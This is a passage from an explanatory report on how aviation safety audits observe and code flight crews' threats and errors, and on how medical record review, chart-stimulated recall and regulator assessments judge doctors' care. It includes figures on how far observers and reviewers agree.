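The scheme has also changed. By 2005, the University of Texas form had three groups of errors (aircraft handling, procedural and communication), and observers recorded only whether the crew detected an error or made no response. The Flight Safety Foundation printed a revised version of the Pittsburgh specimen on this form. The trouble with the airspeed bugs, which ended without consequence in the 2002 version, now leads to an undesired aircraft state on the take-off roll. The captain's silence about the shortened runway, only a mismanaged threat in 2002, is now a crew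 error too. An airline comparing audits from before and after such a revision could mistake a new definition for a change in how crews flew, unless it first recoded the older flights from their narratives.

### Why a harmless error counts

ICAO tells observers to record errors even if they have no consequences. Its example is a breach of the sterile cockpit rule, which in the United States forbids conversation that isn't essential to the flight during taxi, take-off and landing and in most other flying below 10,000 feet. If two pilots chat about football on approach, the observer should record an error, even though pilots who do this usually land safely.

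Whether an error does harm depends largely on what happens next. The wrong waypoint did no harm because someone cross-checked it. If the cross-check had been hurried, the aircraft would have left its route. Suppose an audit finds 20 wrong waypoints, 18 of which crews caught before departure. The airline then knows that its pilots often mistype waypoints and that the cross-check catches 90 percent of the mistakes. It would not know either of these things if observers had recorded only the two flights that went off course.

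A harmless outcome doesn't prove that anyone caught the error, either. ICAO reports that crews made errors on 74 percent of the 100 flights one airline observed between 1996 and 1998, and that 85 percent of the errors were inconsequential. ICAO takes this as evidence of strong defences and of pilots' skill in managing errors. But at the first observations, in 1996, crews trapped only 15 percent of their errors. Nobody can have dealt with many of the harmless errors, which must have done no harm because something else intervened or because the error didn't matter on that flight. An airline needs to know the crew's response as well as the outcome to tell skill from luck.

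Pilots sometimes leave an error alone on purpose, as Joseph and Moulin (2005) point out in *State of the Art LOSA*, a critical review for the French civil aviation authority. A captain who hears a small slip in radio phrasing during a busy approach may judge it safe to ignore and save attention for the runway. The observer would code this as a failure to respond, just as if the captain had never heard the slip. An airline that treated every such entry as poor monitoring would exaggerate the problem.

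The form has a column for whether an error is associated with a threat, and the answer is no for all five errors on the Pittsburgh flight. This doesn't support another of Joseph and Moulin's complaints, that the model behind the form implies that outside threats cause all errors.

### Choosing the observers

Airlines choose observers carefully because the observations depend on their judgment. Management and the pilots' association each draw up a list of acceptable people, and the airline invites those on both lists. This excludes anyone the pilots regard as a spy or managers don't trust to report bad news. Klinect and colleagues want most observers to be ordinary line pilots from the airline. Instructors and check pilots may take part, but they must not grade or correct crews as they usually do.

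The FAA recommends that 10 to 20 percent of the observers come from outside the airline, usually pilots who have worked on audits at other airlines. An airline's own staff can overlook problems they see every day. A pilot who has always used a badly marked taxiway may no longer think of it as a threat, but a visitor will write it down. The airline can also compare its own observers' records with the outsiders'. If insiders record half as many errors on similar flights, they may be going easy on their colleagues, or the outsiders may have misunderstood the procedures. The comparison will be rough, because a team of ten has only one or two outsiders.

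Airlines send observers to fleets other than their own because a Boeing pilot on an Airbus jump seat pays less attention to the fine points of technique and more to how the crew works. But the observer also knows that fleet's procedures less well and will sometimes record an error where there was none.

Observers do not all have to be pilots. At Continental, non-pilots, including former officials of the FAA and the accident investigation board, made about 15 percent of the observations. The airline put them in a simulator and let them observe only once they could land the aircraft. Don Gunther, the airline's director of human factors and safety, told the Flight Safety Foundation that their observations differed very little from the pilots', though he gave no figures. Klinect said observers without a pilot's background were rare elsewhere.

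### Training and recalibration

ICAO allows two days for training observers, and the FAA allows two to three. The LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that the method's developers set up in 2001 to run audits for airlines, takes five days: two in the classroom, two on practice flights, and one to compare results and correct misunderstandings. Observers learn the codes, review the airline's procedures, and practise on scripted cases or videos. They also rehearse how to approach a crew and how to behave on the jump seat.

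The practice flights also test the observers. After one or two of them, a trainer reads each observer's narratives and asks about anything unclear. Good narratives go into the audit. If a narrative lacks detail, the trainer tries to get the missing information from the observer. If the observer can no longer reconstruct the flight, the trainer discards the narrative and sends the observer out again. The coordinator can drop anyone who doesn't reach the standard, so the FAA suggests training more people than the audit needs.

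Trainers care more about the narrative than the codes, because an analyst can use a full narrative to fix a wrong code months later, but without one can't check whether a code is right. Klinect and colleagues tell beginners to write the story of the flight and leave difficult coding to the analysts.

### The roundtable

When the forms come in, an analyst compares every code with the narrative, corrects any errors and adds codes the observer missed. A roundtable of three to five people from different parts of the airline and the pilots' association then reviews all the threats and errors. The FAA excludes the observers from this group.

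The roundtable's members check the entries against the airline's manuals. An observer may have recorded a procedural error because a pilot did not make a certain callout on the approach. If the airline has no written procedure for that callout, the roundtable deletes the error. If an observer has coded a missed call from air traffic control as an incorrect read-back, the roundtable recodes it. No one calculates an error rate until these corrections are made. Managers also find it harder to dismiss bad results that their own departments have checked.

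The roundtable is better at removing false errors than at finding missed ones. None of its members was in the cockpit, so if the observer was looking at a chart while the captain set the wrong frequency, the error goes uncounted. With otherwise competent observers, the final counts are more likely to be too low than too high. If an airline's manuals leave out a sensible precaution, its crews can also skip it on every flight without adding to the error count, unless the observer judges that skipping it increased the risk.

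### The report, and what it costs

The LOSA Collaborative's report is typically about 60 pages long, with a log of every threat and error and the narratives for every flight. A manager who sees that one fleet often flies too fast on approach can look up those flights and read what was going on. The report doesn't identify the observers, so that readers feel free to criticise the observations.

The audit mainly produces a list of targets. The FAA's examples include reducing unstable approaches, shortening pre-departure checklists, finding out what is wrong at two particular airports, and understanding automation errors on a new fleet. Some targets come from comparing the airline with others, which the LOSA Collaborative does not name. In Klinect's example, an airline's crews face an aircraft malfunction on 40 percent of flights, compared with 10 to 15 percent elsewhere, which would be a problem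 for the maintenance department more than for the pilots. ICAO wants the report to describe problems and leave the solutions to the departments that know the work.

In 2005, the LOSA Collaborative charged a relatively small airline about $50,000 and a large one $100,000. Three-quarters of the fee paid for checking the data, analysing them and writing the report. ICAO found that preparing the data usually takes longer than collecting them. Klinect knew of only two airlines, Futura and Lan Chile, that had carried out a complete LOSA without the Collaborative's help.

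The fee doesn't cover the time of the airline's own pilots, which is easy to underestimate. In ICAO's example, observing 100 domestic flights at two a day takes 50 days. ICAO assumes that each pilot can spend ten days observing and four on training and travel, and concludes that four observers are enough. But four observers would cover only 80 flights in that time, so the airline needs five, or seven if it also follows the developers' limit of 15 flights per observer. With a five-day course, those seven would spend a total of 35 working days in training, and the team would then spend 300 to 400 hours writing.

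### How far observers agree

This training is meant to make different observers record the same flight in the same way, but there is little published evidence on whether it does. ICAO, the FAA, and Klinect and colleagues describe the precautions at length, yet none of them reports how often two observers of one flight record the same errors. Klinect's 2005 doctoral dissertation, which the FAA lists as unpublished, might report this, since it is about LOSA as a method of observation.

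*The link between safety attitudes and observed performance in flight operations* compared crews' survey answers with their flying during a LOSA. It reports that its observers were calibrated "to .80 or higher", but the abstract does not name the statistic. If 0.80 is the share of codes on which observers matched, they differed on as many as one code in five. If it is a correlation, it could be high even though the observers disagreed about how many errors there were. For example, if one observer always records exactly twice as many errors as a colleague, their counts are perfectly correlated.

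Calibration on training material also leaves out much of what makes the job hard. In a classroom, everyone watches the same video and knows that it contains errors. In the cockpit, the observer must notice a wrong switch setting while listening to the radio, and may be watching the wrong pilot. To measure agreement between observers in the cockpit, an airline would have to put two of them on the same flights and have them write separate reports. Giving one narrative to two analysts would be cheaper, but it would only test how consistently they code it.

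Joseph and Moulin doubt that observers can agree reliably when using the 2002 categories. If a pilot uses the wrong phrase on the radio, the error could be classed as communication, procedure or proficiency, depending on why the pilot did it. Two careful observers might choose differently, and neither would be clearly wrong. Merging the five kinds of error into three groups, as the Texas form did by 2005, removes some of these choices. Error totals should also be more reliable than category counts, because both observers would count one error.

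### What ordinary flights look like

In October 2004 the University of Texas group presented results from 1,310 US airline flights, and the Flight Safety Foundation summarised the findings. Crews met at least one threat on 90 percent of the flights and made at least one error on 64 percent. Threats came most often from air traffic control, on 47 percent of flights, followed by weather, on 40 percent. Half of the air traffic control threats were difficult clearances and a fifth were runway changes, like the one at Los Angeles. Crews mismanaged 14 percent of the air traffic control threats. They made 43 percent of their errors during descent, approach and landing, and 27 percent before the aircraft left the ground.

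*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports Klinect's account of the LOSA Collaborative's archive to a safety conference. By 2013 the archive held more than 20,000 observations from more than 70 airlines. Crews made some kind of error on nearly all of these flights, compared with 64 percent of flights in the earlier American sample. The difference is not good evidence that pilots got worse, because the archive covers airlines around the world, the coding scheme had changed, and observers may have learned to record more. The same doubts apply to any comparison of error rates over time within the archive.

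About 35 percent of the flights entered an undesired aircraft state, such as a deviation in speed or altitude. Four percent of all the flights had an unstable approach. Crews should normally break off such an approach and try again, but only 3 percent did. In 87 percent of cases they continued and landed uneventfully, and in 10 percent they landed long, short or well off the centreline. An airline that counted only bad landings would have missed about nine in ten of its unstable approaches. Observers could link 30 percent of the unstable approaches to a threat such as a demanding clearance. Klinect attributed the rest to poor hand-flying.

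The archive also has figures for the waypoint example. When crews made mistakes in entering data in the flight management system before departure, they mismanaged 35 percent of them. (Klinect later explained that "mismanaged" refers to a bad outcome, whatever the crew did in response.)

Observers recorded intentional noncompliance on 49 percent of flights. Common examples were leaving out altitude callouts, running checklists from memory and doing taxi duties while still on the runway. In a more serious case, a controller told the crew of a Boeing 777 to keep to 160 knots on the approach. The captain wanted to slow early so the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet and told the first officer to ignore the instruction. The first officer offered to set 160 knots anyway, but the captain refused and never told the controller.

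In that cockpit the captain's intention was plain because he announced it, but observers often have to guess. ICAO's code book lists some errors twice, as intentional and as procedural. A failure to cross-check a change of altitude is code 140 if the pilots meant to skip the check and code 234 if they forgot, although the two look the same from the jump seat. The observer on the Pittsburgh flight chose 140 partly because the crew missed the check several times. Under a general LOSA rule, if a crew misses the same call four or five times in one phase of flight, the observer codes one instance of intentional noncompliance. "It's not perfect, but it gets us close," Klinect conceded. Joseph and Moulin think the only real remedy is to ask the pilots.

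### Do shortcuts lead to other mistakes?

Flights with intentional noncompliance also had many more unintentional errors. Crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights with no recorded noncompliance, 3.9 on flights with one instance, and 7.5 on flights with two or more. This correlation does not establish that breaking one rule causes further mistakes, or that an airline could halve its errors by enforcing its procedures.

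Some of the relationship may well be causal. A crew that skips a checklist may miss a problem the checklist would have revealed. Klinect also reported that about 20 percent of instances of noncompliance were linked to other errors. But observers judged those links from the jump seat, and Joseph and Moulin argue that causes are extremely hard to identify by watching.

Harder flights are another possible explanation, since a crew in trouble might both cut corners and make mistakes. In the archive, the average number of threats was about the same in all three groups, which is some evidence against this. But a count of threats is a crude measure of difficulty. A severe thunderstorm counts the same as a late gate change, and fatigue and quarrels between the pilots don't count as threats.

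Pilots and airlines may also differ. A careless captain will probably skip more checklists and set more switches wrongly, without the first habit causing the second. An airline's long, badly designed checklists may lead crews to take shortcuts and also confuse them into making errors. Because the archive pools more than 70 airlines, a few bad ones could account for part of the pattern. Observers differ too, and a more observant one will record more of both kinds of error, even on identical flights.

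The rule about repeated omissions can also put forgetful pilots in the noncompliance group. Suppose a first officer forgets the same altitude call five times, forgets to switch on the landing lights and sets a wrong frequency. The observer codes the missed calls as one instance of intentional noncompliance and the other two slips as unintentional errors. The flight then joins the noncompliance group, although the first officer broke no rule on purpose. Forgetful pilots will tend to land in that group, and their other slips will raise its average error count.

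Even a causal link might run the other way. A crew that mistypes its route loses several minutes re-entering it, and may then rush through the next checklist from memory to make up time. Totals for a whole flight don't show which came first.

Researchers could test some of these explanations with the data they have. The narratives follow the flight phase by phase, so they could check whether errors became more frequent after the first shortcut. They could also compare flights within one airline, and flights watched by the same observer, to remove some of the differences between airlines and observers. But the forms don't include names, so nobody can compare a captain's flights with and without shortcuts to see whether the errors are due to the shortcut or the captain.

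## How a medical record is reviewed

A doctor who reviews a patient's record usually starts months after the care was given and relies on what other people wrote down, whereas a cockpit observer watches a flight as it happens. Reviewers can use several methods, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same care.

An invented patient, a 61-year-old man with type 2 diabetes, sees his family doctor every six months. Three blood tests over a year show creatinine levels of 85, 110 and 140 micromoles per litre. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove, so a rising level suggests that they are working less well. The first result is normal, the second is near the top of the usual range for a man, and the third is above it. The man feels well, and his doctor's notes are tidy. Each note gives his blood pressure, the state of his feet and his long-term blood sugar, and ends "Diabetes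 stable, continue treatment". None mentions creatinine, and nobody ordered a repeat test, changed a drug or sent him to a kidney specialist.

### Four ways to read it

In an explicit review, the reviewer checks the record against criteria written in advance. A short list for diabetes might include whether the doctor measured blood pressure, examined the feet, tested blood sugar and tested kidney function in the past year. If the record shows all four, it scores 100 percent. A trained clerk could do the check in a few minutes, and a second clerk would probably arrive at the same score. But the list doesn't cover what the doctor did with the kidney test result.

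It is hard to write a criterion that catches a gradual rise in a test result. Suppose the doctor must act on any rise in creatinine of more than 30 percent. The second result is 29 percent above the first, and the third is 27 percent above the second, so a reviewer who compares each result with the previous one finds nothing wrong. But the third result is 65 percent above the first. The criterion therefore has to specify which earlier result to use for comparison, because that choice can determine whether the doctor passes.

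In a free implicit review, the reviewer, normally another doctor, reads the record and judges it by personal knowledge and standards rather than against a list. A reviewer who lines up the three results will see the trend and may call the care poor. Another may begin with the notes, read "Diabetes stable" and move on. If neither gives reasons, anyone reading the two verdicts can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed about medicine or one of them missed a result. But a good reviewer can notice a problem that nobody thought to list.

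*Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting research on harm in healthcare (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026), describes a middle course called structured implicit review. Reviewers still apply their own standards, but a form directs them to particular issues and information. If the form has a question about abnormal test results, the reviewer has to look for them and will almost certainly find the 140. Two reviewers may still disagree about whether it called for a repeat test within weeks or could wait until the next visit, but they will be judging the same result.

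The fourth method divides the work between a nurse, who screens each record for warning signs called triggers, and a doctor, who judges the records the nurse has flagged. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's Global Trigger Tool, a version for hospitals, works roughly this way. In one hospital study that Griffey and colleagues quote, two nurses separately searched each record for 53 triggers and stopped after 20 minutes, however long or complicated the patient's stay. If they found no trigger, the review ended. Otherwise, they looked more closely for harm, compared their results and took them to a doctor, who made the final decision.

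Screening saves doctors' time. Suppose a nurse needs five minutes to screen a record and a doctor needs 20 to judge one. Having doctors read 1,000 records would take 333 hours. If nurses screened them all and flagged 150, the nurses would spend 83 hours and the doctors 50. The price is that no doctor would see the other 850. (Five minutes is realistic for general practice. In the three studies that reported times, Madden and colleagues found an average of 5.3 minutes per record.)

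The nurse flags the diabetic man's record for a doctor if the trigger is a 50% rise in creatinine, but not if it is a doubling, because his level has not reached 170. The doctor may have nothing to report even after seeing the record, because the Global Trigger Tool excludes omissions such as failing to follow up a test. The method of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, an older model for this kind of research, includes omissions but counts an event only if it leads to disability, death or a longer hospital stay, and this patient has had none of those. If his kidneys failed next year, the Harvard method could count the case, but the Global Trigger Tool would still exclude it unless treatment had caused the damage.

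Anyone who wants to check doctors' judgment needs to count omissions, because a lot of bad judgment consists of doing nothing. The reasons for leaving them out are that ideas about necessary care change as medicine advances, and that a reviewer who knows a patient did badly can nearly always think of something the doctor should have done.

### What the choice of method does to the numbers

Madden and colleagues saw more support for trigger tools than for the other methods in general practice, partly because studies that used them found more safety incidents. Those studies found an average of 16.6 incidents per 100 records, compared with 14.4 where reviewers applied a written definition of error and 4.9 where they relied on clinical judgment. Trigger tools have a higher average than written definitions only because of one study, which counted only medication errors and found 26.5 per 100 records.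 Without it, the average for trigger tools is 14.1. The average for clinical judgment comes from only two studies. The studies also covered different practices and patients, so the averages are weak evidence that any method would find more incidents than another in the same records.

Griffey and colleagues leave open which method is best, but their checklist has 44 items that researchers should report, including the reviewers' experience and training, any time limit, whether the review was explicit or implicit, and whether omissions counted. Such detail is needed because, among studies that used the Global Trigger Tool, only 27 percent followed its recommended two-stage process, and 23 percent did not specify their process.

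Adventist Health System, a US hospital group, wanted to replace two first readers with one. It compared the six months before the change with the six months after and found that the more serious harms had risen from 40 to 49 percent of all harms found. It kept the cheaper single-reader system. The result is only partly reassuring, because the share of serious harms would also rise if a single reader missed more of the minor ones.

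### When software does the screening

Software can do the nurse's part. Griffey and colleagues quote a study in which hospital computers produced trigger reports every night. An analyst examined each report, read the patient's record and, if necessary, interviewed staff before deciding whether care had caused harm. The computer searches for missed diagnoses, described earlier, divide the work in much the same way.

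A program can screen every record, so the first stage no longer needs a sample. For the diabetic man, it could compare each creatinine result with all the earlier ones instead of only the previous one. A language model could also read the notes and flag that none of them mentions the kidneys. Neither program could determine from the record why the doctor did nothing.

Griffey and colleagues still call record review the gold standard, and note that the clinical judgment behind it is also the basis for developing algorithms. An algorithm built on doctors' past verdicts may therefore miss what those doctors missed. A fair trial would give doctors a mix of flagged and unflagged records without telling them which were which. The unflagged records would provide an estimate of how much the software misses, and the doctors would have no reason to assume that every record had a problem.

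### What the notes leave out

A record can show that the laboratory reported a creatinine of 140 on a certain day and that the doctor continued the same drugs a week later. It cannot show why, unless the doctor wrote that down. If there is nothing in the notes about the kidneys, the doctor may never have seen the result, may have misunderstood it, or may have rung a specialist and forgotten to make a note. A reviewer who assumes that anything missing from the notes was not done will be unfair to doctors who write little, but giving them the benefit of the doubt will excuse some who were careless.

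Good notes can mislead too. CPSO, Ontario's licensing body, recommends a format with four headings: what the patient reports, what the doctor finds, the assessment and the plan. The doctor's reasoning belongs under the assessment, but "Diabetes stable" is enough to fill that section. A doctor can also fill in a complete entry from a template, or copy the last visit's conclusion, without thinking much about the patient. The invented record would probably score well for record keeping.

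Electronic records do not necessarily make review easier. *Using Chart Review and Chart-Stimulated Recall for Resident Assessment* (2018), a guide for doctors who supervise trainees, lists a focus on billing and a lack of documented reasoning as possible barriers to reviewing these records.

### Asking the doctor why

In chart-stimulated recall, an interviewer goes through a doctor's own records with them and asks for the reasoning behind their decisions. Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley (2017) explain in *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* that examiners use it in medical education and professional certification. With the diabetic man's record, the interviewer would show the doctor the three results and ask how he had interpreted them, because the same gap in the notes could have very different explanations.

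| The doctor's explanation | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|
| He never saw the last two results, because they went to a shared inbox | The practice has a faulty system, which has probably affected other patients |
| He saw the rise, put it down to dehydration and meant to repeat the test | He had a reason, but no reliable way of remembering to check it |
| He rang a kidney specialist, who advised waiting | The care was better than the notes |
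| He thinks 140 is normal for a man with diabetes | He lacks knowledge that he needs for all his diabetic patients |

The interviewer can check some of these answers. If results were lost in the inbox, other patients' records should show the same gap. A phone call that nobody wrote down is harder to confirm. A doctor who has forgotten the visit may also work out a plausible reason on the spot, without meaning to deceive anyone. A good explanation is therefore only moderate evidence that the doctor reasoned well at the time. A bad one is stronger evidence of a problem, since the doctor can't make sense of the results even with them in front of him.

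Interviews are slow, so assessors have to choose which records to discuss. CPSA's *Summative Assessment Chart Stimulated Recall Package* (2021), a form from Alberta's licensing body, allows about two hours to discuss 10 of the 30 charts already reviewed, or about 12 minutes each. The assessor should preferably pick charts that caused concern, and afterwards write down any concerns that remain. This is a sensible way to clear up doubts, but it does little to detect poor thinking behind tidy notes, because the assessor is unlikely to ask about charts that caused no concern. Adding two or three charts at random would help.

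### How much the interview changes

In *Performance assessment. Family physicians in Montreal meet the mark!* (2002), Goulet, Jacques and colleagues combined office visits, record review and these interviews to assess family doctors. For *Assessment of family physicians' performance using patient charts* (*Evaluation & the Health Professions*, 2007), researchers in Quebec used the random sample described earlier, 25 family doctors with 25 to 40 charts each. Between January 2001 and November 2004, they tested whether reviewers agreed with one another about the charts and how much their ratings changed when an interview was added.

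| What reviewers rated | Agreement between charts alone and charts plus interview |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 81% |
| Chart keeping | 75% |
| Treatment plan | 74% |
| Clinical investigation | 69% |

Ratings of investigation, which covers the tests a doctor orders, differed nearly a third of the time. Ratings of diagnosis differed least often, perhaps because doctors usually write down what they think is wrong with a patient but seldom record why they did not order a test. Ratings of chart keeping differed in a quarter of cases, even though the charts were the same. A reviewer may not realise that a note leaves out something important until the doctor mentions it.

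The researchers concluded that chart review alone appears to miss some important information about the quality of care. The percentages do not show whether the interviews usually made doctors look better or worse, so they do not establish whether chart review is too harsh or too lenient.

The level of agreement between reviewers also affects how these results should be interpreted. It was moderate, with a kappa of 0.44 to 0.56. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two reviewers each rated half the charts good and half poor, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they agreed on 75 percent. On those assumptions, a second reviewer who reread the charts would differ from the first on 25 percent of them, which is about as often as the interview ratings differed from the chart ratings.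 The interview probably caused most of the changes if the same reviewer gave both ratings, but if different reviewers gave them, much of the difference could be ordinary disagreement.

### From selection to decision in Ontario

Ontario's peer assessment combines a record review and an interview in one visit. A doctor selected by CPSO fills in a questionnaire about their practice, which staff use to find an assessor who does similar work. The assessor may have a different specialty. For example, CPSO might send a dermatologist who knows laser tattoo removal to assess a family doctor who offers it. The doctor learns the assessor's name before the visit and can report a conflict of interest.

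According to CPSO's *Quality Assurance Program*, doctors can also look up the assessment protocol, review their own records against it and correct any faults before the visit. The college encourages this because it wants doctors to improve. However, the newest records may then show better care than usual, just as a flight crew may fly more carefully when an observer is in the cockpit. Older records, made before the doctor knew about the assessment, are better evidence of the doctor's usual care.

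The visit takes half a day to a full day. The assessor may pick patients at random from the appointment book, and reads their records while the doctor stays available for questions. The assessor doesn't need patients' consent to read their records, but does need it to watch the doctor with them. The discussion afterwards is meant to give the assessor what CPSO calls the "story of the patient". The assessor then judges how well the doctor takes histories, examines patients, orders tests, chooses treatment and monitors the results. This judgment rests partly on explicit standards, such as regulations, college policies and clinical guidelines, and partly on the assessor's own experience and judgment. The diabetic man's creatinine would come up under monitoring if his record were picked.

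The assessor sends a written report to the college within three weeks, and the doctor receives it with a decision about ten weeks after the visit. If the college's committee has concerns, it may let the doctor respond in writing, with anonymised charts as evidence of improvement, or discuss the concerns with a medical adviser. It can then order a second assessment focused on the earlier faults. In more serious cases it can require retraining or restrict the doctor's practice.

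### What replaced the random visit

Random selection for these visits is ending. The most common reason for one is now age. CPSO assesses doctors at 70, unless it has done so in the previous five years, and then every five years while they still practise. For younger doctors, it introduced a self-directed programme in 2020. CPSO's *FAQS* describes the aim as assessing practices only when necessary. About 20 percent of eligible doctors take part each year. They spend roughly 12 hours over three months on a survey, a profile of their practice, a review of their own charts, an exercise with practice data and a plan for improvement. A medical adviser reads the plan and may coach the doctor by telephone.

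This reaches many more doctors than the visits, which covered roughly 6 percent of them a year. But the college sees only the survey and the plan, and nobody from outside reads the charts. The doctor who passed over the rising creatinine may well spot it when he reviews his own work, but if he doesn't, the college has no way of finding out.

More than 30,000 doctors took part in the college's quality programmes during the first five-year cycle, which ended in October 2025, according to CPSO Dialogue's *CPSO Begins Second Five-Year Quality Cycle* (2025). The vast majority chose the self-directed programme. In the second cycle, which runs from 2026 to 2030, every practising doctor must complete either the self-directed programme or an assessment. The visits at 70 may also become less common. The Ontario Medical Association's guide, *CPSO’s Quality Improvement Program*, reports that the college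 has added self-directed options for doctors aged 70 to 79. However, the college's FAQ still describes a mandatory assessment at 70.

Quebec still sends inspectors to read charts, but it uses risk factors to choose which doctors to inspect. Under Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Règlement sur l'inspection professionnelle du Collège des médecins du Québec* (2019), an inspector may examine records, conduct a structured interview or watch the doctor at work. Collège des médecins du Québec's *Rapport annuel 2024/25* (2025) reports 208 individual visits in the year to March 2025, along with 763 questionnaires sent to doctors. Inspectors found faults including poor follow-up of test results, as in the invented record, and diagnoses with little support from the clinical work-up. The college does not say how common each fault was. It was also redesigning its inspections, and in October 2026 it published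 an article headed "Pourquoi faire évoluer l'inspection professionnelle?" (why change professional inspection?).

About 150 doctors a year go through Alberta's programme, some because they have risk factors for complaints and others at random, according to CPSA's *Help, I've been selected for PAF!*. The process begins with a standardised chart audit. CPSA's *PAF Information Sheet* (2023) says that assessors don't know how a doctor was selected. An assessor who knew that a doctor had a high risk score might take a missing note about creatinine as another sign of carelessness, but give a randomly chosen doctor the benefit of the doubt. The college can also use the random group to test its risk score. If the high-risk doctors' charts were no worse than the others, the score would be a poor way to decide whom to visit.

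## How far chart reviewers agree

If two reviewers would give different verdicts on the same chart, the result for the doctor depends partly on who reads it. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different reviewers reach the same judgment on the same case. Researchers have measured it many times in chart review and usually found it low, especially when reviewers had to judge how well a doctor acted rather than what happened to the patient.

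### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of charts that two reviewers rate the same way. This share can be high even if the reviewers rarely agree on which charts show poor care. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 charts and rate the care in each as good or poor. The table gives invented results for two hospitals.

| | Most care good | Half the care good |
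|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers say good | 82 | 42 |
| Only the first says poor | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second says poor | 8 | 8 |
| Both say poor | 2 | 42 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the first hospital, each reviewer faults ten charts. If each had drawn those ten out of a hat, they would still have agreed on about 82 charts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), nearly all of them charts that neither had drawn. Kappa allows for this:

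kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the first hospital, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. Eighteen charts there were faulted by at least one reviewer, and the reviewers agreed on only two of them.

Real reviews show the same effect. In the Canadian study *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three reviewers worked in pairs and answered a yes-or-no question about the cause of each patient's bad outcome. One pair agreed on 65 percent of cases and another on 75 percent, but their kappas were almost the same, at 0.30 and 0.33.

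Kappa is distorted when nearly all cases fall into one category, as Mafra, Miraglia and colleagues (2020) point out in *A prospective evaluation of inter-rater agreement of routine medical records audits*. They used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. By that measure the first invented hospital scores 0.80 and the second 0.68, which reverses their order. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* reports an experiment comparing seven such indices, in which plain percent agreement predicted true reliability best and AC1 came second. So a low kappa doesn't prove that the reviewing was careless. But if the purpose is to find poor care, it matters a good deal that the reviewers agreed on only two of the 18 charts, a count that doesn't depend on how chance agreement is estimated.

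Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories. For scores, researchers usually use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between charts. Suppose the quality of care in a set of charts has a standard deviation of 10 points, and a reviewer's errors have one of 20. The variances are 100 and 400, so the intraclass correlation is 100 / 500, or 0.2. If the standard deviation of quality were 20 instead, the same reviewers would have an intraclass correlation of 0.5. A low figure can therefore mean that the reviewers are erratic or that the charts are too similar to tell apart.

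Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, separated these sources of variation. In the British part, 22 hospital consultants reviewed the records of 191 older patients and rated how preventable each death was on a five-point scale. Differences between the cases accounted for 27 percent of the variation in ratings. Another 14 percent came from some consultants being consistently harsher than others. The remaining 58 percent was inconsistency, including individual consultants' reactions to particular cases. A finer scale from 0 to 100 was no more reliable.

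### Diabetes, lung disease and old age

The reliability of chart review depends on the illness. In *Profiling Quality of Care* (Hofer, Asch and colleagues, 2004), 12 reviewers completed 496 structured implicit reviews of 70 patients' records from 26 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Each review covered a year of treatment. The intraclass correlation for a single review was 0.46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, but 0.16 to 0.26 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease, and for a group of acute conditions.

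The reviewers' random errors and personal biases were about as large for diabetes as before, but collectively they saw more variation in the quality of care between patients. Hofer and colleagues connect this with the evidence behind each treatment. Medicine has well-tested standards for managing diabetes, so doctors broadly agree on what should have happened. They have less evidence to go on with an acute illness, where careful doctors may defensibly disagree. The figures would look the same, though, if these sites gave all their lung patients much the same care.

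*Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) is less encouraging about patients with several illnesses at once. It covered 313 frail older people at eight sites of a managed care programme. The researchers gave 180 of the charts to two reviewers each, either doctors or nurse practitioners who specialised in the care of older people. Reliability exceeded 0.40 for five measures of the patients' outcomes, but for no measure of process, meaning what the staff did. Reviewers had trouble distinguishing well-managed cases from badly managed ones, some were harsher than others, and doctors differed systematically from nurse practitioners.

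A US government summary, *Peer review organizations may need to reconsider*, describes a similar gap between professions. Nurses and doctors who read the same records had fair to moderate agreement about complications, but agreed about the quality of care only slightly more often than by chance.

### Did the care cause the harm?

Many studies ask reviewers a narrower question, whether medical care injured the patient, and reviewers disagree even about that. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) analysed 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 doctors, using records from 51 hospitals in New York State. Both doctors found such an injury in 757 cases, or 10 percent. In 971 cases, or 12.9 percent, their disagreement was extreme. The share of records in which a doctor found at least slight evidence of an injury ranged from 9.9 to 43.7 percent across doctors, even after the researchers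 standardised the rates.

Reviewers agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat. This is a problem for checking judgment, because a missed diagnosis is better evidence of a doctor's thinking than an infected wound is. Leaving out such failures can make a review more reliable, but it also excludes cases like the diabetic man's rising creatinine.

Reviewers agree even less about negligence than about injury. Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert compared three independent sets of reviews of 500 records from hospitals in Utah and Colorado. Kappa was 0.40 to 0.41 for whether care had injured the patient, and 0.19 to 0.23 for whether negligence caused the injury. The rates of injury and negligence varied substantially with how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be. The Institute of Medicine relied on data from this kind of review for its well-known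 2000 estimate of deaths from medical error.

In most of these studies, each reviewer saw only some of the records, so a reviewer who seemed harsh might just have had worse cases. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) avoided this in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* by giving all 30 doctors the same 319 case reports. Each report described a patient who did badly after leaving hospital. The most lenient doctor blamed medical care in 7 percent of cases and the harshest in 68 percent. The doctors were unanimous in seven cases, and in all seven they judged that care was not to blame. The median kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.26. Neither years in practice nor previous reviewing experience explained how harsh a doctor was.

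Some of this disagreement arises because reviewers differ in what they count as preventable, though each is fairly consistent. In one smaller study, when a second person reviewed the same records, kappa was 0.66 for whether harm had occurred but only 0.03 for whether it was preventable. When the same person reviewed the records again, kappa for preventability was 0.64.

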